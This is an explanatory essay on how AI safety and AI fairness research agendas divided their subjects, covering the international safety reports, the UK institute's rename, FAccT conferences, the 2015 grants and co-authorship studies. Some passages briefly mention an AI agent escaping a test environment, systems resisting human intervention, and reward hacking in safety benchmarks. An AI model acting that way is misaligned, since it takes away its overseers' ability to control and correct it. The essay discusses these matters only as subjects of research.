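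The report defines bias as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews". This definition combines the statistical and moral senses of the word, which Campolo and colleagues had kept separate. A table in the report lists hiring data that reflects past favoritism as "historical bias", even though a tool that accurately reproduces that favoritism makes no statistical error.

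Bengio and the other writers presented bias as a problem that engineers couldn't simply repair. They described proofs that a system may be unable to meet every definition of fairness at once, and studies suggesting that the conflicts are often small in practice. They also gave an example of a correction that went wrong. Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various ethnicities, possibly because its developers had tried to make its images more diverse.

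### Why the 2026 edition left it out

The second edition came out in February 2026 with a narrower subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limited it to "emerging risks", which they defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote acknowledges that the previous edition had also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The section headings changed as follows:

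| Type of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same four |
| Malfunctions | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

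In the foreword, Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so careful analysis can be especially valuable there, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues added that the Bletchley Declaration had recognized both the particular risks of frontier systems and broader effects on fairness, accountability and privacy.

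The first reason doesn't clearly exclude bias. The 2025 edition reported that researchers were still discovering subtler forms of bias in the newest models, such as in how they respond to dialect. The 2026 edition also kept scams and sexual images made without consent, which are well-documented harms, so the boundary doesn't separate present harms from future ones. Carina Prunkl, who had criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in 2020, was one of the two lead writers.

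The second reason is better. It resembles the handover in *Concrete Problems*, except that Bengio could name an official panel with a broader task. Whether policymakers lose anything depends on how well that panel covers discrimination.

The 2026 edition still says, in its background chapter, that current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. The 2025 edition treated the dominance of English in that data as a source of bias. The 2026 edition lists the poor performance among several limits on what the systems can do, along with their trouble with unfamiliar interfaces. Speakers of these languages are equally badly served in either case, but the newer description doesn't suggest that anyone has treated them unfairly.

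### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In 2025, between the two editions, the British government changed the remit of the AI Safety Institute, which helped run the report's secretariat. The government had launched the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the change departed significantly from the original mandate, which had included social harms as well as extreme risks.

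Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Computer Weekly reported that his department said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team at the institute would work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

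Ministers described this both as a change of focus and as a continuation of existing work. Ten days later, Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations" and that others were addressing bias and free speech. Parliament published the letter as *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). In a written statement to the UK Parliament, however, he said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work didn't center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025).

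People who work on the social effects of AI objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, was alarmed at the exclusion of bias. Other experts feared that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Hogarth defended the change as continuity, and safety researchers were drawing similar lines. Two months later, three of the government agency's staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which also left out bias.

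The British decision came before the narrower report of 2026, and the renamed institute helped organize it. The order of events alone doesn't show that the government influenced the writers. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

### Focus on severe risks, or neglect of present ones

One argument for the narrower scope is that few people can test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the work requires rare expertise and, often, secret information. Britain already has an equality regulator and a data protection regulator, but neither can run such a test. The danger has also grown. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

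There is also a political argument against a government institute testing for bias. The 2025 international report counts a chatbot's leaning towards progressive or conservative views as a form of bias. An institute that measured such leanings would have to decide what a neutral answer was, and its opponents would accuse it of censorship whatever it decided. The pairing of bias with freedom of speech suggests that ministers had this in mind. The argument is weaker against testing whether a model ranks equally qualified applicants differently by race.

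Critics reply that discrimination is already harming people, and that a regulator can't take over the institute's work without the institute's access to AI companies' models, some of which it has tested before release. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed the data behind the hospital software's scores to explain its fault. If the one public body with early access doesn't look for bias, regulators may have to wait until people complain.

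Security work can also raise questions of discrimination. Suppose a company scans conversations for signs of criminal use, and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent users who write standard English but 3 in 1,000 who write in another dialect. An evaluator who counts only the criminals the monitor catches will miss this difference, although comparing false alarm rates between groups would reveal it and require little extra equipment.

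Both sides could accept a specialized institute if somebody else had the access and money to do the remaining work. Kyle's assurance that others were addressing bias is therefore the most important part of the decision, but it alone doesn't show that they had that access and money. If Hogarth was right that the institute had always concentrated on security, the change stopped little research. It still removed a public commitment that critics could have held the government to.

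### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

A second meeting in Singapore, in May 2026, moved the boundary again. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) kept to technical research on general-purpose AI and explicitly excluded narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. But they expanded "societal resilience" from a single paragraph in 2025 to one of four main areas because incidents had multiplied. This area covers preparing society for failures and misuse that developers don't prevent.

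The agenda also groups its priorities into seven policy areas. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but also child safety and image-based abuse, and mental health and consumer protection. The agenda cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported within a year that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes. It also calls for trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health, which would start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do.

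These additions show that safety researchers no longer leave all present social harm to others, but none of the seven areas is discrimination. This is probably because bias in a ranking is hard to notice, as it was in the hospital software, whereas an abusive image has a victim who can report it. The reason can't be that discrimination is too well understood to need more research, because the agenda includes image-based abuse even though Bengio and colleagues described the science of preventing it as "comparatively mature" and said that the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt it. The agenda does ask researchers who study AI's effects on society to consider underrepresented people, including the estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI.

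In other respects the 2026 agenda has moved towards the accountability documents. It found that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and concluded that better methods would not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". *Concrete Problems* had called only for methods. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including auditability, traceable identity and human oversight. Auditability was also one of the five FAT/ML principles, but the companion report includes it to manage the risks of autonomous agents, and fairness is not among the ten.

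## How later accountability agendas kept or moved the boundary

The accountability documents of 2016 and 2017 were mainly about software that judges people. Some of the same writers later took up carbon emissions, war and the power of large companies, and by 2026 their main conference was inviting papers on AI safety. They also began to ask whether anyone should build a given system at all, a question the FAT/ML principles did not address. Loss of control over AI remained a minor part of their agenda.

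### Regulators, faces and workers

In the AI Now Institute's 2018 report, Meredith Whittaker, Kate Crawford and eight co-authors argued that the agencies already overseeing fields such as health, education and welfare should regulate AI in those fields. They doubted that a "national AI safety body" would know enough about each field, and cited the US regulators of aviation and road traffic as models.

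Regulating AI sector by sector makes sense for the hospital software that underestimated how sick Black patients were, because a health regulator should know why cost is a poor measure of illness. It is less suitable for a language model that advises patients, grades essays and writes software. If an agent gets out of its developer's test environment, no sector's regulator is clearly responsible. Few products like these existed in December 2018.

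The 2018 report was much stricter about face recognition than the 2017 one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and researchers at Berkeley had used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 photos of arrested people, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave an error rate of nearly 40% for nonwhite members, which can't be right, since Congress had about 100 of them and the software made only 28 mistakes. The ACLU had found that nearly 40% of the mistakes involved people of color, who held about a fifth of the seats.

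Better photos might prevent such mistakes. But Whittaker and colleagues also wanted communities to have the right to reject face recognition entirely, because of the danger of constant mass surveillance. As Nabil Hassein argued about the police, a more accurate program would only increase that danger.

They objected on different grounds to affect recognition, software that claims to read emotions or personality from a face. Much of it relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that everyone shows a few basic emotions in the same way, which other psychologists dispute. A university in Minnesota had considered using such software to watch students through a webcam and tell the teacher how they felt. A student it labeled angry would have had no obvious way to prove otherwise.

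Another of their cases shows why they wanted to move the focus "from parity to justice". The US immigration agency ICE had changed its risk assessment software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. An auditor who compared detention rates or error rates between ethnic groups would have found no gap, because the program treated everyone equally badly. The agency had also intended this result.

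The 2018 report also treated technology workers as a check on their employers. That March, news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance program, and employees there and at other companies protested. Whittaker and colleagues asked companies to tell workers what their work was for, let them refuse it, and protect whistleblowers.

*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) described a wider set of opponents, including tenants who fought face recognition in their buildings and students who protested against contracts with border agencies. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, the report concluded that such groups had done more than corporate ethics statements to make companies and governments set limits. The AI Now Institute was not a neutral judge, since it had joined the ACLU's campaign against Amazon's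 sales of face recognition to government agencies. In 2018 the institute had asked for strict regulation of affect recognition, but its first recommendation in 2019 was a ban on using the technology in important decisions, such as whom to hire or what to charge for insurance.

Crawford and Whittaker made AI's effect on the climate one of the five themes of their 2019 opening talk, which the AI Now Institute published as *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). In its 2018 report, the institute had already called for an account of the energy and low-paid labor that go into an AI system. These harms occur even if the finished system never makes a decision about anyone. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who worked on the 2019 report, later made a similar argument when they widened the safety researchers' idea of side effects.

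### The first FAT* conferences

The FAT/ML workshops grew into a conference called FAT*, which first met at New York University in February 2018 with Solon Barocas as general chair. It joined the ACM in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT after the 2020 meeting, according to FAccT's historical note.

Most topics in the first FAT* call for papers were things a researcher could define or measure, such as audits, explanations of a model's output, and the translation of legal and ethical ideas of fairness "into mathematical objectives". Law, policy and social science shared one of six reviewing areas. The second FAT* call had eight areas, including one for empirical studies and one for law, policy and "Humanistic/Critical Analysis". It also added the effects of algorithmic experiments, which Barocas had written about in 2016, to the topics. Neither call listed weapons, jobs or the environment,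 although both said their lists were incomplete.

The two best-paper prizes in 2018 went to quite different work. One paper calculated how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become fairer. The other, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, studied a score that a Pennsylvania county used to screen calls about child abuse, and examined the agency as well as the statistics.

### Five traps

At the second conference, in January 2019, five researchers argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that their field had drawn its boundary too tightly around the model (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). They were criticizing their own work as much as anyone's. Of the five, Andrew Selbst had been an editor of the 2017 AI Now report, and Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped write the FAT/ML principles.

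Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, which they call abstraction. Selbst and colleagues thought this was a mistake when dealing with fairness, because fairness is a property of the whole court or company that uses the software, not of the software itself. They described five errors that this kind of abstraction can lead to.

The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a bail tool recommends detaining 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants, and its maker guarantees equal treatment. Judges overrule the tool and release 20 of those Black defendants and 60 of those white defendants. The court then detains 18% of the Black defendants and 14% of the white defendants, though the tool recommended detaining 20% of each group. The maker can't honestly promise a fair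 result without knowing how judges use the recommendations.

The *portability trap* is to reuse a solution where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and the same method can sort job applicants, borrowers or defendants. An employer may want a résumé screen that rarely rejects a good candidate, because passing a bad one leads only to an unnecessary interview. In a court, the most important error to avoid may be rating a harmless person high-risk and keeping them in jail. Selbst and colleagues added that methods for adapting a model to new data don't solve this, because they represent the new setting only as a change in the statistics. The importance weights in *Concrete Problems* have the same limit, since they can't correct for a change in which mistakes people can tolerate.

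Researchers fall into the *formalism trap* when they take a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. US regulators use a rule of thumb that compares hiring rates. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and others turned this rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact in 2015. But in law, falling below 80% doesn't settle the case. The employer may defend its test as relevant to the job, and the applicants may answer that it refused an equally effective test that would have excluded fewer women. A formula that uses only the hiring rates can't represent these arguments.

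The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people change their behavior when the software arrives. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants, among other things, how many of their friends had been arrested. Once defendants realize what the question is for, some will lie, and a score designed for honest answers will no longer work as intended. Judges may also gradually focus on preventing another crime and give less weight to other purposes of a sentence, such as rehabilitation and deterrence, because the score measures only the risk of another crime.

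Finally, the *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must be software. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release nearly everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, without scoring anyone's risk. A researcher who starts with the tool will never consider this option.

Selbst and colleagues suggested considering the traps in reverse order, so that the first question is whether to build anything. The option without software isn't necessarily fairer. If prosecutors are quicker to charge one group with violent crimes, a release policy based on charges will also discriminate, so it needs the same scrutiny as a risk score.

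"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" acknowledges a limit to its remedy for the framing trap. A model of everyone who affects a defendant would be too complicated to use, so the paper proposes including at least one social element, such as the judge, alongside the technology. A researcher who adds the judge but omits the police widens the boundary but still chooses what to leave out.

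### The ACM's nine principles

In October 2022 the ACM's US and European policy committees issued the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, with Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) as lead authors. It lists nine principles, two more than the 2017 statement. Several of the changes fill gaps in the earlier statement, which Matthews also helped write.

| Question | 2017 principles | 2022 principles |
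|---|---|---|
| Should the system exist? | Not covered | It needs a scientific basis, explicit authorization and wide acceptance among the people it affects |
| What follows a bad test? | Not covered | The organization mitigates the harm and records when it would suspend or end use |
| Who may inspect it? | Privacy or trade secrets can justify limiting access to qualified people | The same, but they don't justify limiting outside scrutiny |
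| What about the climate? | Not covered | Developers report estimated emissions and keep them reasonable for the accuracy needed |

The 2022 principles would require the grocery chain whose first hiring tool rejected 27% of good female applicants to do something about it, though Baeza-Yates and Matthews did not specify how much. They also wrote that organizations are responsible for "entire systems as deployed in their specific contexts", which is close to the argument about framing.

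The first principle would rule out the satirical company that turned old people into food, because its victims would not accept it. Real cases are harder, because the statement has no rule for deciding between affected groups that disagree. A police force could say that crime victims welcome its face recognition, but the people it watches most might object. The statement is clearer about science and, like the AI Now reports, rejects software that infers personality from faces.

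Some of the new advice resembles *Concrete Problems*. Systems should report their confidence in each output so that people can step in when it is low, and maintainers should check whether the inputs have drifted from those the designers expected. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also thought the principles mattered most where people have little chance to intervene. But their examples are still decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, credit and criminal justice, and they did not discuss a system that resists intervention.

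### War, power and general-purpose models

The FAT/ML and ACM principles did not cover weapons. In November 2022, the leaders of FAccT issued a statement on Iran and on the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where drones had hit a kindergarten and a refugee camp. They called the risks of autonomous weapons "increasingly pressing" and invited research on technology in armed conflict and state oppression.

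According to FAccT's executive committee, the ACM told it in 2024 that conferences may not make public statements like the one the committee had made on Israel and Gaza, and then refused to approve the 2025 conference until the committee removed that statement. The dispute concerned the organizers' statements, not which papers they could accept. By July 2026 the conference's website listed a committee statement on AI warfare.

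AI Now's objections to military AI are mostly about error and blame. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. Military Is Using AI to Help Plan Iran Air Attacks*, chief scientist Heidy Khlaaf warned that armies might use fast AI systems to avoid accountability for mistakes, and that the models were too inaccurate for life-and-death decisions. More accurate models would weaken the objection about error but not the one about accountability, because a commander who approves hundreds of targets a day could still blame the software for the wrong ones.

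General-purpose models brought the two communities closer, at least nominally. In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 others signed a statement that mentioned language models and manipulation. They said their research had long anticipated harm from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability". The signers included Andrew Critch, who had co-written MIRI's second agenda, and Thomas Dietterich, an early signer of the 2015 open letter. The signers told policymakers, "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future". Someone worried about loss of control could agree that governments should use those tools and still doubt that the tools would be enough for much more capable systems.

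The accountability side has also kept the concentration of power on its agenda, while the international safety report dropped market concentration in 2026. Whittaker and colleagues had noted in 2018 that very few companies could build AI at scale. In AI Now Institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, co-director Sarah Myers West said that AI was pushing down wages and harming the environment, and that the public should have a say in whether and how anyone uses it. Selbst and colleagues had made whether to use the technology at all their first question, and that question had since become a demand for democratic control.

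### "Purely hypothetical concerns"

FAccT received a record 985 full papers for its 2026 meeting, up from 812 the year before (FAccT, 2026). Its 2026 call for papers has an area called "Power and practice" and lists labor, antitrust and the environment among its topics. It also lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety".

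The call excludes papers without "deep engagement with the social components" of computing and papers "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". The organizers say this is because the conference tries to influence real-world problems. They kept the same wording in the call for FAccT 2027, with submissions due in November 2026.

The exclusion doesn't cover all work about the future. The calls welcome studies of "real or envisioned" systems and of technological foresight, and Selbst and colleagues had asked engineers to work through "what if" scenarios before launch. Impact assessments also deal with harm that hasn't happened yet. So a paper about the future can qualify if it deals with actual people and institutions, but a proof about an idealized agent and its off switch, like those MIRI hoped for in 2014, probably would not.

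Loss of control is also less hypothetical than it was when the first FAT* conference met. A study would seem to meet both conditions if it examined how an agent escaped a company's test environment, who was supposed to be monitoring it, and what happened to the people whose systems it entered. A purely mathematical paper on fairness, of the kind that shared the top prize in 2018, might now have more trouble being accepted.

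## Whether the documents shaped what researchers did

Histories of AI safety often give *Concrete Problems* a founding role, but it is easy to credit a famous document with research that had started before it came out or would have happened without it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe its five problems as the agenda from which the field's main branches "emerged", including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. However, Amodei and colleagues listed transparency separately, as one of six related problems, and cited work on it that Chris Olah had already published.

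### The 2015 grants

The best-documented effect of any of these texts is on funding. In January 2015, days after the open letter came out, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he explained. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says their agreement moved him to give. Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" the previous August, so the letter probably didn't cause his worry, but it may have persuaded him to pay for academic research.

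The Future of Life Institute published the research priorities alongside its call for proposals. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 grants. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had just made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 to fund more of the strong proposals. The institute has given the total as $7.1 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. The individual awards in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.70 million. The table sorts the awards by subject, though several would fit in two rows.

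| Subject | Grants | Total (millions) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure and explainable systems | 9 | $1.56 | Thomas Dietterich, on systems that detect unfamiliar situations |
| Long-term AI policy | 1 | $1.50 | Nick Bostrom, for an Oxford-Cambridge research center |
| Human values, intentions and ethics in machines | 8 | $1.41 | Stuart Russell, on inferring what people want |
| Control of advanced or self-modifying agents | 5 | $0.63 | Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, on agents that accept correction |
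| Economy and markets | 3 | $0.48 | Michael Wellman, on trading programs and financial crises |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 | Moshe Vardi, for a summit on the future of work |
| Law, weapons and research ethics | 3 | $0.38 | Heather Roff, on human control of weapons |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $0.29 | Katja Grace, for AI Impacts |

Technical research on reliability, values and control received 54% of the money. Projects on the economy, law and weapons received 13%, although Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had begun their list with those subjects.

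None of the project summaries is about discrimination between social groups. Vincent Conitzer came closest, hoping that an AI system able to make moral judgments could help people recognize their own partiality. The grants have the same gap as the priorities, but this doesn't prove that the text caused the gap, because the rejected proposals are not public.

The rules of the competition mattered too. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and some applicants considered withdrawing. The funded projects included rather little deep learning, although nothing in the research priorities discouraged it. Open Philanthropy thought the preference for smaller proposals might be part of the reason.

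The grants also link the 2015 texts to *Concrete Problems* (2016), because half of its authors had taken part in a grant program based on the 2015 priorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved. This is close to the problem that he and his co-authors soon called scalable oversight. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer program for gifted high school students. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

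### Work that would have happened anyway

Open Philanthropy reviewed the program when the projects had been running for a year and a half. It judged nine of them promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these people would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The same was true of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

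It had also become more concerned about researchers relabeling their existing work. For example, a laboratory that has always studied how classifiers handle blurred images might add a paragraph about safety to its next grant application. The list of safety projects would grow, but the laboratory would run the same experiments as before.

Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the program it was reviewing, and Daniel Dewey, who made several of these assessments, had helped write the priorities and run the competition. The doubts in the review are more convincing because its writers had reason to play them down.

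The review also reports that a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts, because a particular official acted on the letter. Open Philanthropy suspected that the interest around the grants had also contributed to a US military program on explainable AI, but it had no specific information about a connection.

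### Money for accountability research

The accountability side attracted comparable sums two years later. In January 2017, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million went to centers at Harvard and MIT. AI Now, FAT/ML and five other organizations shared the remaining $1.7 million. AI Now was to study bias, data collection and healthcare, and FAT/ML was to hold a research conference. The first FAT* conference met in February 2018.

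In October 2017, the month AI Now published its second report, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a position at AI Now on AI and civil rights. Neither funder cited the FAT/ML principles or an AI Now report as its reason. They paid for organizations and events, whereas the Future of Life Institute had used a list of priorities to invite projects. A well-received report may still have helped AI Now convince donors.

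Later funding programs kept fairness separate from AI safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years on fairness in AI, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The NSF announced up to $9.5 million for the 2022 winners. An NSF official said that the agency had already funded such research "for some time". More recently, the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million for Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that plans to invest more than $500 million over five years in areas such as labor, democracy and education.

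### Benchmarks, surveys and laws

Researchers soon built tests for several of the 2016 problems. In November 2017 a DeepMind team that included Viktoriya Krakovna released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight small games for learning agents. Four of them test for side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration and distributional shift. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach a goal without running into hazards. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) counts the Safety Gym paper among the influential work on safe exploration. Amodei co-wrote both that paper and the 2016 agenda, so Safety Gym is weak evidence that the agenda changed other people's plans.

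Williams and Yampolskiy, at the University of Louisville, are a better example of outside uptake. When they described the field of AI safety in 2021, they listed the five problems from *Concrete Problems* first, and they placed AI's effects on society and culture outside the scope of their own paper. Other groups replaced the list, including DeepMind's safety researchers, who published a scheme in 2018 with specification, robustness and assurance as its three headings. Counting citations of *Concrete Problems* wouldn't show how much it influenced research, since researchers can cite a paper without changing their plans.

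Machine learning researchers' opinions did change. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% wanted their field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the two surveys may have defined safety differently. The later one defined it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and few engineers would oppose those goals.

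On the accountability side, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation resembles the FAT/ML advice on contesting decisions, but the advice could not have influenced it. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, three months before the 13 authors met at Dagstuhl, and a 1995 EU directive already had a similar article. Canada's impact assessments resemble the FAT/ML Social Impact Statement, but both could have followed the environmental impact statements that US agencies have had to write since 1970. New York City's task force has a firmer connection, since Barocas and Whittaker were members and could bring the ideas with them, whether or not anyone else had read the documents.

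### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two communities are. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the main machine learning meetings. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% matched only ethics terms and 9.5% matched both.

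They then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figures for each side are lower, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a collaboration across the divide is included in both sides' figures but only once in the total. That works out to about 77 collaborations between ethics researchers and 36 across the divide for every 100 between safety researchers, so 177 out of 213 are within one side. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within one side.

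That calculation has no category for authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the 4,564. Roytburg and Miller apparently either assigned each of them to a side or left them out. If these authors were left out, the 83.1% figure excludes many of the people who connect the two communities.

Some of their other results are also less dramatic than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two sides. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are evidently scattered among themselves as well.

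The study doesn't make comparisons with other fields, and specialists in computer vision and translation probably also write mostly with their own colleagues. It also can't show whether the 2016 paper set the scope of safety research, because its sample begins in 2020 and Roytburg and Miller took some of their safety terms from surveys organized around the paper's five problems. Research that fitted the list was therefore more likely to count as safety.

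### How narrow safety research is

Roytburg and Miller describe safety research as centered on very capable systems, deception and existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set out to challenge that picture. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They screened 2,783 candidates, kept 383 and sorted those by type of risk.

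The most common of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight types was noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training examples or corrupted images. A lack of monitoring was second, and systems that misunderstand what people require of them were third. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on agents that resist correction and the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, as practiced in aviation or medicine.

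Much of the disagreement comes from where each pair looked. A search for "robust" finds papers by many engineers who have never considered themselves part of an AI safety community, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. Roytburg and Miller covered later years, when large language models had become the main subject, and based their description of the field on its history rather than on a count of topics.

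The two studies are easier to reconcile on discrimination. None of the eight types is about unequal treatment of social groups, though Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias in their discussion and include some work on privacy. Safety researchers can study a wide range of technical failures and still leave fairness to others, as Amodei and colleagues did. But they evidently went beyond the five problems on the 2016 list. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that adversarial attacks were a substantial, separate subject, whereas Amodei and colleagues had treated them only as a related problem, under security.

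### Telling a cause from a record

FHI, MIRI and the FAT/ML workshop all existed before January 2015 and already worked on different things. Some of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* also had researchers before the paper appeared. In July 2015, eleven months earlier, the Future of Life Institute funded Brian Ziebart to study prediction under covariate shift and Daniel Weld to prevent "unintended, harmful side-effects". The documents probably recorded a division more than they created it, though they could still have strengthened it by showing newcomers which problems belonged to which field.

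A study of co-authorship from 2010 onward would help to separate these explanations. If the two groups were already as far apart in 2014 as they were later, the documents can't have caused the gap. If the gap widened soon after 2016, the documents might have contributed, but so might the new conferences and the rapid growth of deep learning.

Comparing growth in topics that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed with growth in those it omitted would be more informative. Suppose papers on safe exploration rose from 20 a year to 60 after 2016, while papers on a similar but unlisted problem rose from 20 to 50. The list might then explain about 10 of the 40 additional papers on safe exploration. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications had grown since 2016, but they assumed that deep learning was part of the reason. Fairness research also grew greatly after Amodei and colleagues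 left the topic to others, so a field could grow without being on their list.

The most direct evidence may be in the Future of Life Institute's files on its 2015 applications. If reviewers rejected several proposals to study discrimination because the subject wasn't among the research priorities, the text helped to draw the boundary. If nobody proposed to study it, applicants were already leaving the subject out before any reviewer applied the priorities.
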